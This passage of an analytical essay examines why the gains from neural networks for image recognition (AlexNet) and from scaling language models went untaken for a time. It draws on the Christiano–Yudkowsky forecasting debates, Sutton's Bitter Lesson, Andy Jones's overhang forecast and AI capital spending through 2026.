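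To recognise the gains, a funder needed a graph of performance, and gwern asks which graph anyone should have believed. Someone could have drawn one for reading digits. The best neural networks had an error rate of 5.0% in 1989 (on a different test), about 0.7% in 1998, 0.4% in 2003 and 0.35% in 2010. But support vector machines would have appeared on the same graph, with 0.8% in 1998 and 0.6% in 2003. Both error rates were approaching zero, so the natural conclusion was that computers could now read digits.

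A more useful graph would have shown how each method's error on pictures fell as it got more examples and computing power. NORB, a 2004 collection of photographs of toys, was perhaps the first large enough to draw such a graph for objects. Training each method on a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand of these photographs would probably not have cost much money. But a specialist in photographs had little reason to spend months measuring how quickly a less accurate method improved.

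Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky run into the same problem in one of their 2021 conversations. Christiano imagines arguing with Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. He would say that it fit the trend for neural networks if you traced it backwards. Yudkowsky would object that nobody had been measuring that trend, so Christiano could not invent it afterwards. Christiano would answer that nobody had measured it because neural networks had been worse than the older Go programs until about two years before, and the likely benefit was too small to justify a large effort.

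That answer fits photographs quite well and is close to gwern's trap. gwern agrees that progress would have looked smooth to people who knew what they were doing, with ability rising gradually from the 1980s. But a trend that people can draw only afterwards would not have helped a funder in 2005.

### Small fields with little at stake

If nobody could have recognised the gain in image recognition until shortly before 2012, the researchers who missed it were not passing up a gain they could see. Their failure to take it is then consistent with the weaker form of the efficient-market argument, that competitors take the gains they can see. But that weaker form doesn't support the forecast that progress will come in small steps. In Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, another part of the 2021 discussions, Rob Bensinger points out that even a perfectly efficient market is not omniscient, so undiscovered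 facts about what is easy to build can still lead to surprises.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replies that the record of other technologies is still some evidence about AI. If discoveries in other fields very rarely have a large and immediate effect, there may be a common reason that nobody has identified yet, and it may apply to AI as well.

Christiano defends small steps on the grounds that useful things generally take a lot of work and that larger rewards attract more people to do it. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it was worth much, so hardly anyone was working on the problem and the brothers could get ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky sums up the position as allowing for a secret only where the industry is tiny and the invention is nearly worthless at first. Cotra adds that Christiano expects smooth progress in things that many people are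 trying to improve, such as the cost of a mile of travel, but the height a machine can fly may jump if almost nobody is trying to raise it.

Go is another of Christiano's examples. He says that Go programs could improve so much because people had invested extremely little in them before (Christiano and colleagues).

AlexNet only partly fits this defence. Just six teams entered the classification contest in 2012, and the prize was mostly prestige. But Christiano himself describes AlexNet, along with the transformer, as a big win by a group that was small relative to the rest of its field. His general rule is that a project larger than everything before it can make giant improvements, while a small one needs luck or unusual talent, and that such luck gets rarer as a field grows. He considers the transformer a much smaller win than AlexNet and expects later wins to be smaller still. He admits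 that the size of the transformer's gains counts against his view.

### Where the field begins and ends

Someone who believes that crowded fields advance in small steps can always explain a large jump afterwards by defining the field narrowly. In 1903 few people were working on aeroplanes, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. In 2012 only a handful of people were training deep networks on large photographs. A few more teams were in the ImageNet contest, and computer vision as a whole was a busy discipline. Whether AlexNet was a surprise in a crowded field or an ordinary event in an empty one therefore depends on how the field is defined.

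Christiano answers that his claim does not depend on defining the task narrowly. He would be surprised if a method few people worked on suddenly overtook the best existing one at any task people care about a lot, even one as broad as making money. He grants that this sometimes happens but thinks it accounts for a minority of progress. When much is at stake, people usually notice a promising method and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, whereas in small areas nobody pays attention until it already has.

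Researchers who worked on recognising photographs mostly ignored the traffic-sign result of 2011, and they had only about four months to react to the Lugano group's striking CIFAR-10 score before the 2012 ImageNet contest. This is how Christiano expects people to behave in a small field. But Google bought Hinton's company five months after the contest, so either the stakes rose extremely fast or people had underestimated them all along. The second possibility is a problem for his argument, because it would mean that a field can be valuable even when few people work in it.

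Speech recognition is harder for him to explain. Large companies had competed in it for years, yet one of Microsoft's deep networks matched an older system when trained on less than a sixth as many recordings. This was the most impressive of five comparisons. But companies began testing deep networks within a couple of years of the Toronto result, which fits his account.

Agreeing on a number in advance would stop anyone from redefining the field afterwards, and Christiano offers a few. He expects that within a few years of 2021, a clever idea worth as much as a fourfold increase in computing will be very surprising. He would count it as significant evidence against his view if DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, by a factor of ten in computing on translation within a year.

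Nobody knows how AlexNet would score on that scale, but we can estimate it crudely. Xerox and INRIA removed about a fifth of their errors by describing each picture with some 16 times as many numbers. If every further 16-fold increase had removed another fifth, getting from the runner-up's 26.2% error rate to AlexNet's 16.4% would have taken descriptions about 340 times as long. This estimate extrapolates from only two data points, and AlexNet may have used much more computing than its rivals, which would reduce its real advantage. Still, the gain looks far larger than fourfold. Christiano's limits apply to the more crowded field of the 2020s, so AlexNet does not break them, but limits set in 2011 would have had to allow for a gain this large.

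### One insight or many, and an easy stretch of progress

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky lists sudden advances, including the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 (a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins). He doesn't list AlexNet, although it seems to fit his argument that a system with 19 out of 20 critical insights can have far less than 95% of the effect.

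The measurements support his claim about the network's effect but not the one about its performance. Without dropout, the best single network that Hinton's group could train got about 51% of the 2010 contest pictures right with its first guess, which is about four fifths of AlexNet's 62.5%. But that was slightly worse than the 2010 winner, so the network would have persuaded nobody.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what the missing insight was in their 2021 debate (Christiano and colleagues). Yudkowsky says it was how to train deep networks without the signals growing out of control or dying away. He traces it to people who stacked restricted Boltzmann machines, simple two-layer networks that learn without labels, to get good starting weights. Christiano thinks small insights accumulated from different places, including rectified units and residual connections. Yudkowsky concedes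 that the history doesn't strongly favour either view.

The tests of individual methods tend to support Christiano's view. Dropout was worth about six points and most other refinements one or two, while pretraining added nothing when labels were plentiful. But these tests don't show why people looked for better units and starting weights. Glorot and Bengio were trying to understand why deep networks trained so badly without pretraining, which is some evidence that the detour through pretraining led others to these improvements, as Yudkowsky believes.

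Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, thinks AI is especially likely to pass a milestone during an unusually favourable period of technical progress, and gives AlexNet and the move of neural networks to GPUs as his example. But he expects AI to pass most milestones at other times. He argues that because thousands of people contribute to computer science, its ideas have been spread out enough to keep progress fairly steady.

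The move to GPUs was certainly an easy stretch, since game players had already paid for the chips. It was also visible in 2009, when the Stanford team published speed-ups of 13 to 73 times. Shulman's remark would be a poor excuse if people could identify such stretches only afterwards. Hardly anyone believed that networks would keep improving with more computing, but a reader of the Stanford results who did could have expected rapid progress somewhere within a few years.

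### What each side would have had to predict in 2011

At the end of 2011, a forecaster knew two winning scores from the ImageNet contest, error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%. In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggests a bet on this kind of forecast, in which both would see the values for 2010 and 2011, without the longer graph, and guess what came next.

Christiano would presumably have extended the trend and guessed an error of 23% or 24% for 2012. Yudkowsky would probably have said much the same, because he believes that a steady trend on a benchmark will usually continue at least once more, partly because researchers aim at the benchmark itself. Both would have been wrong by about seven points.

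To get credit for predicting AlexNet, Christiano would have had to say in advance that object recognition was a small enough field for a sudden improvement, and that speech recognition, which had more funding, would improve more steadily. The results fit that prediction only loosely. AlexNet made 36% fewer errors than the previous year's winner, and the deep networks for speech made between 7% and 32% fewer than the systems they replaced.

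Yudkowsky would have had to predict that scores on several benchmarks would jump because someone had found an overlooked technique. He could not have named the technique or the benchmarks, and he says his view allows such jumps but does not require them in any particular year.

An older forecast, by the economist Robin Hanson, is no more specific. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson argued in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that AI would arrive gradually, as farming and industry had, with each invention helping people to make the next. The path from video games to graphics cards to AlexNet fits this forecast, but an error of 23% in 2012 would also have fit it.

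Yudkowsky thinks the disagreement would show up more clearly across a collection of benchmarks. Suppose, for example, that Christiano had given a jump as large as AlexNet's a 3% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 10%. AlexNet would favour Yudkowsky by a little over three to one. If they had given the same probabilities for other benchmarks, each one that stayed on trend would favour Christiano by 97 to 90, and sixteen of those would cancel out AlexNet. To settle the disagreement this way, they would have had to choose the benchmarks before seeing the results.

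## How the delay compares with the delay in scaling language models

AlexNet is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often large gains go untaken. A later case in the same field involved much richer companies. Between 2017 and 2022, most companies that could afford to build very large language models (programs that predict the next word of a text) did not, even after measurements published in 2020 suggested that larger models would do better.

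### From a Montreal word model to ChatGPT

Neural language models beat older methods well before AlexNet. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues trained a network that learned a list of up to 100 numbers for each word. They expected words with similar uses, such as "cat" and "dog", to get similar numbers, so that a training sentence about a cat would also make sentences about dogs more probable. The usual method, the n-gram model, counted how often short runs of words occurred in the training text.

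The group compared the methods by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that a model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. On a mixed collection of about a million English words, the best n-gram model had a perplexity of 312 and the best network 268, or 252 when the researchers averaged a network's predictions with those of an n-gram model. On 14 million words of news, a similar average had a perplexity of 109, compared with 117 for the best n-gram model. This gain was small for a training run that took about three weeks on 40 processors.

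Each word in the news experiment involved about 10 million weights, so five passes took roughly

6 × 10 million × 70 million ≈ 4 × 10^15 FLOP.

Bengio and colleagues divided the work by giving each processor some of the output units instead of some of the text. On a fast network, the processors spent only a fifteenth of their time exchanging numbers. A cluster in 2003 would have needed a similar method to train AlexNet's last three layers, and at least one university laboratory already knew how to use one.

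*Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, 2010) used a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward. Combining several such networks gave about half the perplexity of a standard n-gram model. In a speech recogniser, the networks reduced the number of wrong words by about 18% on sentences from the Wall Street Journal. The reduction was about 5% on a harder test, though there the n-gram model had learned from much more text. These results came two years before AlexNet but did not set off a comparable rush, perhaps because they improved one part of a speech recogniser and did not make anything new possible.

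Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It lets each position in a text draw directly on all the earlier positions, so a GPU can train on every position at once instead of going through the words in order. The AI company OpenAI used this design for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). GPT-3 could also do a new task when given a few examples before a question, without any change to its weights. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let the public talk to a model of this kind.

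### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's error to its number of weights, its training data or its training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured error by the loss, the average logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). With enough text, a model with *N* weights had a loss of about (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076, so each doubling of *N* cut the loss by about 5%. For 1.5 billion weights, the size of the paper's largest model, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a probability of one in ten for the correct token. For 175 billion it gives 1.60, or one in five. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the formula is a straight line, which is easy to extend to larger models.

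Extending the line is still risky. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the largest sizes they tried, but noted that it must flatten eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local summary of measurements rather than a theorem, because its slope can differ from one setting to another.

A buyer also can't tell from a lower loss what the model can do. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an outside analyst had to extend the published results of GPT-3's eight sizes separately to forecast scores on particular tasks.

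The law also led people to use computing power inefficiently. Kaplan's group recommended using most of any extra computing power to train larger models and only a little to train on more text. A revision in 2022 favoured smaller models trained on more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights as the company's earlier model, Gopher, and learned from four times as much text. It performed better with almost the same training compute. The 2020 law was therefore right that larger training runs would produce better models, but it overstated how large the models needed to be.

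### The two cases on the same measures

| Measure | Recognising photographs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Last ingredient available | Labelled photographs in 2010, dropout in July 2012 | Transformer in 2017 |
| First convincing result | AlexNet, October 2012 | GPT-3, May 2020 |
| Rivals spent heavily | 2013 to 2014 | By mid-2022, and more after ChatGPT |
| Cost of the demonstration | About $1,000 for two graphics cards | About $5 million for computing, perhaps $10 million for labour |
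| Money that potential backers had | Small research grants; a large company could have found $1 million to $3 million in 2003 | About $100 billion a year at three companies |
| People who saw the early evidence | Mainly specialists, including about 1,000 who heard Hinton recommend GPUs in 2009 | Anyone who followed AI, since the results were public and widely discussed |
| What held others back | Doubts about neural networks, slow computers and too few labelled photographs | Doubts that larger models would repay their cost, other research plans and possibly the supply of chips |

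A convincing result took longer to arrive in language modeling, the better-funded field. AlexNet came three months after dropout and about two years after the ImageNet contest photographs were released, while GPT-3 came three years after the transformer. OpenAI spent part of those three years on smaller models, and the results of each gave it a reason to pay for the next.

In 2012, a large company could have paid for as much computing as GPT-3 used, but it would have had no good method for using that much on text. At the graphics card prices in Epoch AI's simulation of a giant 2012 training run, the cards would have cost about $16 million. The transformer was published five years later.

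OpenAI's rivals then took about two years to train something clearly larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute of the main models:

| Model | Company | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 5.46 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| LaMDA | Google | 5.54 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 5.63 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
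| PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 |

At the estimated price of GPT-3's computing, PaLM's would have cost about $40 million. Most teams in the ImageNet contest had switched to neural networks within 14 months of AlexNet. Publication dates somewhat exaggerate the difference between the two delays, because a company may work on a large model for a year or more before announcing it, while contest teams must submit by a deadline.

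### The price of proof

In 2012 Krizhevsky could settle the argument over whether neural networks were good at recognizing photographs with hardware that cost about as much as a good computer. GPT-3 took nearly 700,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet and about 5,000 times as much money, counting the full price of AlexNet's two graphics cards, so nobody could train it without persuading someone who controlled a large budget. Training GPT-3 also took more kinds of people. A participant in the discussion behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* compared projects like it to experiments at particle accelerators, because separate teams have to run the experiments, maintain the machines, develop the algorithms and look for problems.

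Much of the evidence was far cheaper to produce than GPT-3 itself, though. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights, all trained on 300 billion tokens. If cost is proportional to training compute and the largest model cost $5 million, the smallest cost about $3,600 and the five smallest together about $150,000. A well-funded university laboratory could therefore have plotted the lower part of the curve. But it could not have shown how well a model with 175 billion weights would perform a new task after seeing a few examples, the result that impressed people most.

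A sceptic with $150,000 could check whether the scaling trend followed a straight line, but only a company could afford to check whether continuing it would produce useful results. For photographs, one cheap experiment had answered both questions.

### A curve from 1993

Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs extrapolated a neural network's errors in *Learning Curves* (1993), long before 2020. Their method was meant partly to avoid wasting computing on poor designs. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) credits the group with what seems to be the first learning curve fitted to observed errors.

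Their method uses the error rates on the training examples and on new ones. As the number of training examples grows, the error on new examples usually falls and the error on the training examples rises, with both approaching the same value. Suppose a program trained on 10,000 digits gets 1% of them wrong, and 3% of new ones. If both errors approach that value at the same rate, it lies halfway between them, at 2%. If measurements at several smaller sizes show that the gap between the errors halves whenever the number of examples doubles, then at 40,000 examples the gap will be a quarter as wide and the program will get 2.25% of new digits wrong.

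The group had added filters to LeNet and wanted to know whether the new version was worth training for three weeks on 60,000 digits. From three measurements on smaller sets, the researchers predicted that its error would be less than half that of the old network. They ran the full training, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

gwern could not remember a graph that should have warned people about neural networks, but this was at least part of one. It told a laboratory what more examples would do for a network it had already designed, on digits. It did not relate error to the size of the network or to training compute, so nobody could have read from it what a network a thousand times larger would do. Cortes and colleagues also found that errors fell more slowly on harder tasks. A reader who applied that to photographs would have expected to need a great many examples, at a time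 when nobody had them.

Curves of this kind gradually became more useful. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) traces the predictable effect of model size, data and computing to work by Hestness and colleagues in 2017, three years before Kaplan's paper. By then, power laws had appeared in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) warns that such studies often lacked statistical tests or comparisons with other formulas, and treats the power law as only a good candidate.

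Even with those doubts, the curve published in January 2020 gave managers an estimate of how much a given amount of computing would lower the loss, though they still had to guess what the lower loss was worth. Managers at IBM and AT&T had no such published estimate in 1995.

### Doubting the method and doubting its size

Few people in 2005 believed that neural networks were the way to recognise photographs, whereas in 2020 nearly everyone working on language accepted them. Google had invented the transformer, used a smaller one called BERT in its search engine, and made a larger one called T5, which was about eight times the size of GPT-2. The dispute was about whether making such models another hundred times larger would be worth the money.

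Many specialists were unimpressed by GPT-3. According to gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing", and the consensus was that OpenAI had wasted a colossal amount of computing on moderate improvements in test scores. The participants in the discussion that produced the comparison with particle accelerators, however, found it remarkable that larger models and more data were enough to produce GPT-3's abilities. Neither group was a random sample of the field, but their disagreement suggests that the public evidence was not decisive.

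In a comment on a 2020 post about GPT-3, gwern suggests that OpenAI's rivals had the computing power but lacked "the courage of their convictions". In this account, Google Brain wanted results it could soon put into products. DeepMind expected to build general intelligence piece by piece, with the brain as a guide, and had enough money to be patient. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it gained more from betting on an idea that its rivals rejected.

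Gwern's explanation is an outsider's guess about what people inside the laboratories believed. Other readers proposed more ordinary reasons. One reader could not see what Google would do with GPT-3, which probably cost far more to run than the program that suggested words in Gmail and might not be much better at it. Another asked whether Google's approach might be right for the next five years. Both laboratories moved strongly towards larger models within two years, which fits gwern's explanation fairly well. But it would also fit if managers had waited for better evidence and then got it.

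By the strict definition, the whole field left the gain from scaling language models untaken only briefly. The ingredients existed from 2017, but the clearest published evidence came in January 2020, and OpenAI released its results four months later. OpenAI's rivals didn't take the gain until about 2022, even though they could read the same papers and had more money. Their delay was much shorter than the neglect of neural networks in the 1990s, but it is a better counterexample to the efficient-market argument, because in the 1990s computing was too expensive and the evidence came from digit recognition.

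### Sutton's lesson

Two essays used stories like the one told about AlexNet to say what should happen next. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019) that general methods able to use more computing eventually outperform those that build in human knowledge.

Sutton's explanation is that most research projects are too short to benefit much from the falling price of computing. If computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, it gets only about three times cheaper during a two-year project, so a researcher who wants results by then does better by building knowledge of the problem into the method. Over twelve years, computing would get a thousand times cheaper, and a general method that can use it overtakes one that researchers have tuned by hand. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer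 vision. In vision, researchers first looked for edges and simple solid shapes, then designed ways of describing small patches of a picture, and finally dropped all of this for deep networks.

The 2012 contest fits Sutton's account well. The Tokyo team used patch descriptions that people had spent years designing, while AlexNet learned its own. But AlexNet also had some knowledge built in through convolution, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Networks without convolution did far worse on small photographs. Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few assumptions worth keeping, so his lesson is to build in little knowledge rather than none.

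Speech recognition raises a similar difficulty. Sutton cites the hidden Markov model as a general method that beat methods built on human knowledge in the 1970s. Forty years later, deep networks outperformed systems that relied on it. A researcher in 1995 who followed Sutton's lesson could reasonably have stayed with hidden Markov models and given them more data.

Sutton's four examples are also all cases in which the general method had already won, whereas Jeff Dean's bet on more computing in 1990 had failed. Sutton's lesson doesn't specify when a general method will succeed or how much it will cost. For language in 2019, it correctly favoured a larger transformer over one with rules of grammar added. But Kaplan's curve would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to spend $5 million in 2020 or wait until 2024.

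### Jones's forecast

In late July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, asked whether the same thing was about to happen on a larger scale. *Are we in an AI overhang?* defines an overhang as a period when people could already build transformative AI but haven't because nobody has realised it is possible. This is broader than a hardware overhang because it includes a lack of belief. Jones doesn't mention AlexNet, but his definition closely matches the popular account of it.

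Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, with "timelines measured in months", because large technology companies could afford them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, which he rounded to $100 billion in all. A model 100 times larger than GPT-3 might cost $1 billion or more, or about 1% of that total. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that would take longer to reach the market.

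He also went through what might prevent this:

- **The scaling law might fail.** Kaplan's paper expected its own formulas to break down at about three times GPT-3's training compute.
- **Text might run out.** A run 1,000 times larger would need some 10 trillion tokens by Jones's estimate. He thought that the world's books alone could supply them.
- **The machines might not work together.** Connecting 500 GPUs is much easier than connecting 500,000.
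- **There might not be enough chips.** GPT-3 used about 1% of the data-centre chips that Nvidia sold in a quarter, so a project 100 times larger would take a whole quarter's sales.
- **Competition might remove the profit.** If several companies trained similar models, none could charge much for them.

The forecast was wrong about timing. Nine months later, a reader pointed out that no company had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's training compute. Jones agreed, called his post "pretty 'shrill'" and wished he had made more specific predictions. He had assumed his strong reaction to GPT-3 was typical, but it was unusual. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, the longest period he thought "months" could cover. PaLM, the largest model on the 2022 list, fell just short at eight times.

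Jones was eventually right about the size of training runs. If training compute kept growing about 4.3-fold a year after PaLM, the largest models would have passed 100 times GPT-3's compute around the beginning of 2024, three and a half years after his post. The 2026 training run that MIT FutureTech prices at $105 million is roughly 300 times the size of GPT-3's. That is a larger increase than Jones had in mind, at about a tenth of his figure for the cost, partly because chips improved while companies waited.

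Jones was right about the budgets but misjudged how willing the people in charge of them were to spend. He wrote that the orders-of-magnitude overhang was still there, but that persuading those with the money to use it was "apparently much harder" than he had thought. His mistake is a reason for caution about accounts of the 1990s that blame a lack of money, because in 2020 the money and the published evidence were both there and the spending still took years to follow. Chips and wiring may explain some of the delay, but they can hardly explain all of it, since PaLM-sized runs would have needed only about 8% of a quarter's sales of data-centre chips.

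### Idle gains in a field this rich

By 2026 companies were no longer hesitating. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the year. The three companies in Jones's calculation planned to spend almost ten times the roughly $60 billion he had assumed for buildings and equipment. Some of this spending is for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but most of the growth is for AI.

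Companies now spend so much that it is unlikely a known method lacks computing that would obviously improve it. In 2020, a hundredfold increase in computing would have taken 1% of three companies' budgets. Multiplying four companies' 2026 spending by 100 would take about $73 trillion a year, more than half the world's output. Single training runs have more room to grow, because a run 100 times larger than one costing $105 million would cost only $10.5 billion. But several companies now measure how their models improve with size, and they would have to take the chips for a much larger run away from serving paying customers or from other research.

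Companies should also be quick to buy whatever a promising method lacks, such as labelled data. Labelling ImageNet in 2000 might have cost up to $1 million, which is a tiny fraction of a budget this size. Companies should find small improvements to existing models quickly too. A refinement that reduced the need for new equipment by 1% could save the four companies as much as $7 billion a year, so they have good reason to pay people to test thousands of possible refinements.

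This money does less for approaches that few people work on, because most of it buys chips and buildings for methods that already work. The success of those methods also raises the standard that new ones have to meet. A method that does badly at small sizes can still fall into gwern's trap, which may be harder to escape when a competing method has had years of expensive tuning. A method that needs a different kind of chip gains little from the investment, just as neural networks gained little from the processors of the 1990s.

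Lack of computing power no longer keeps people from trying such a method on a small scale. MIT FutureTech uses a rental price of $1.50 an hour for a modern GPU. At that price, the arithmetic in AlexNet's training run would cost about 50 cents, and a hundred trial runs would cost about $50. Someone would still have to believe the method was worth months of work, and if it gave convincing results only at the size of GPT-3, a funder would have to risk millions of dollars on it with little evidence.

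The spending may not last. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) finds that the four companies and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. In a Bank of America survey in November 2026, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest spenders to announce a cut within six months. A deep cut could leave many chips underused. Researchers could then get large amounts of computing cheaply for neglected methods, much as video-game cards once provided cheap computing for neural networks.
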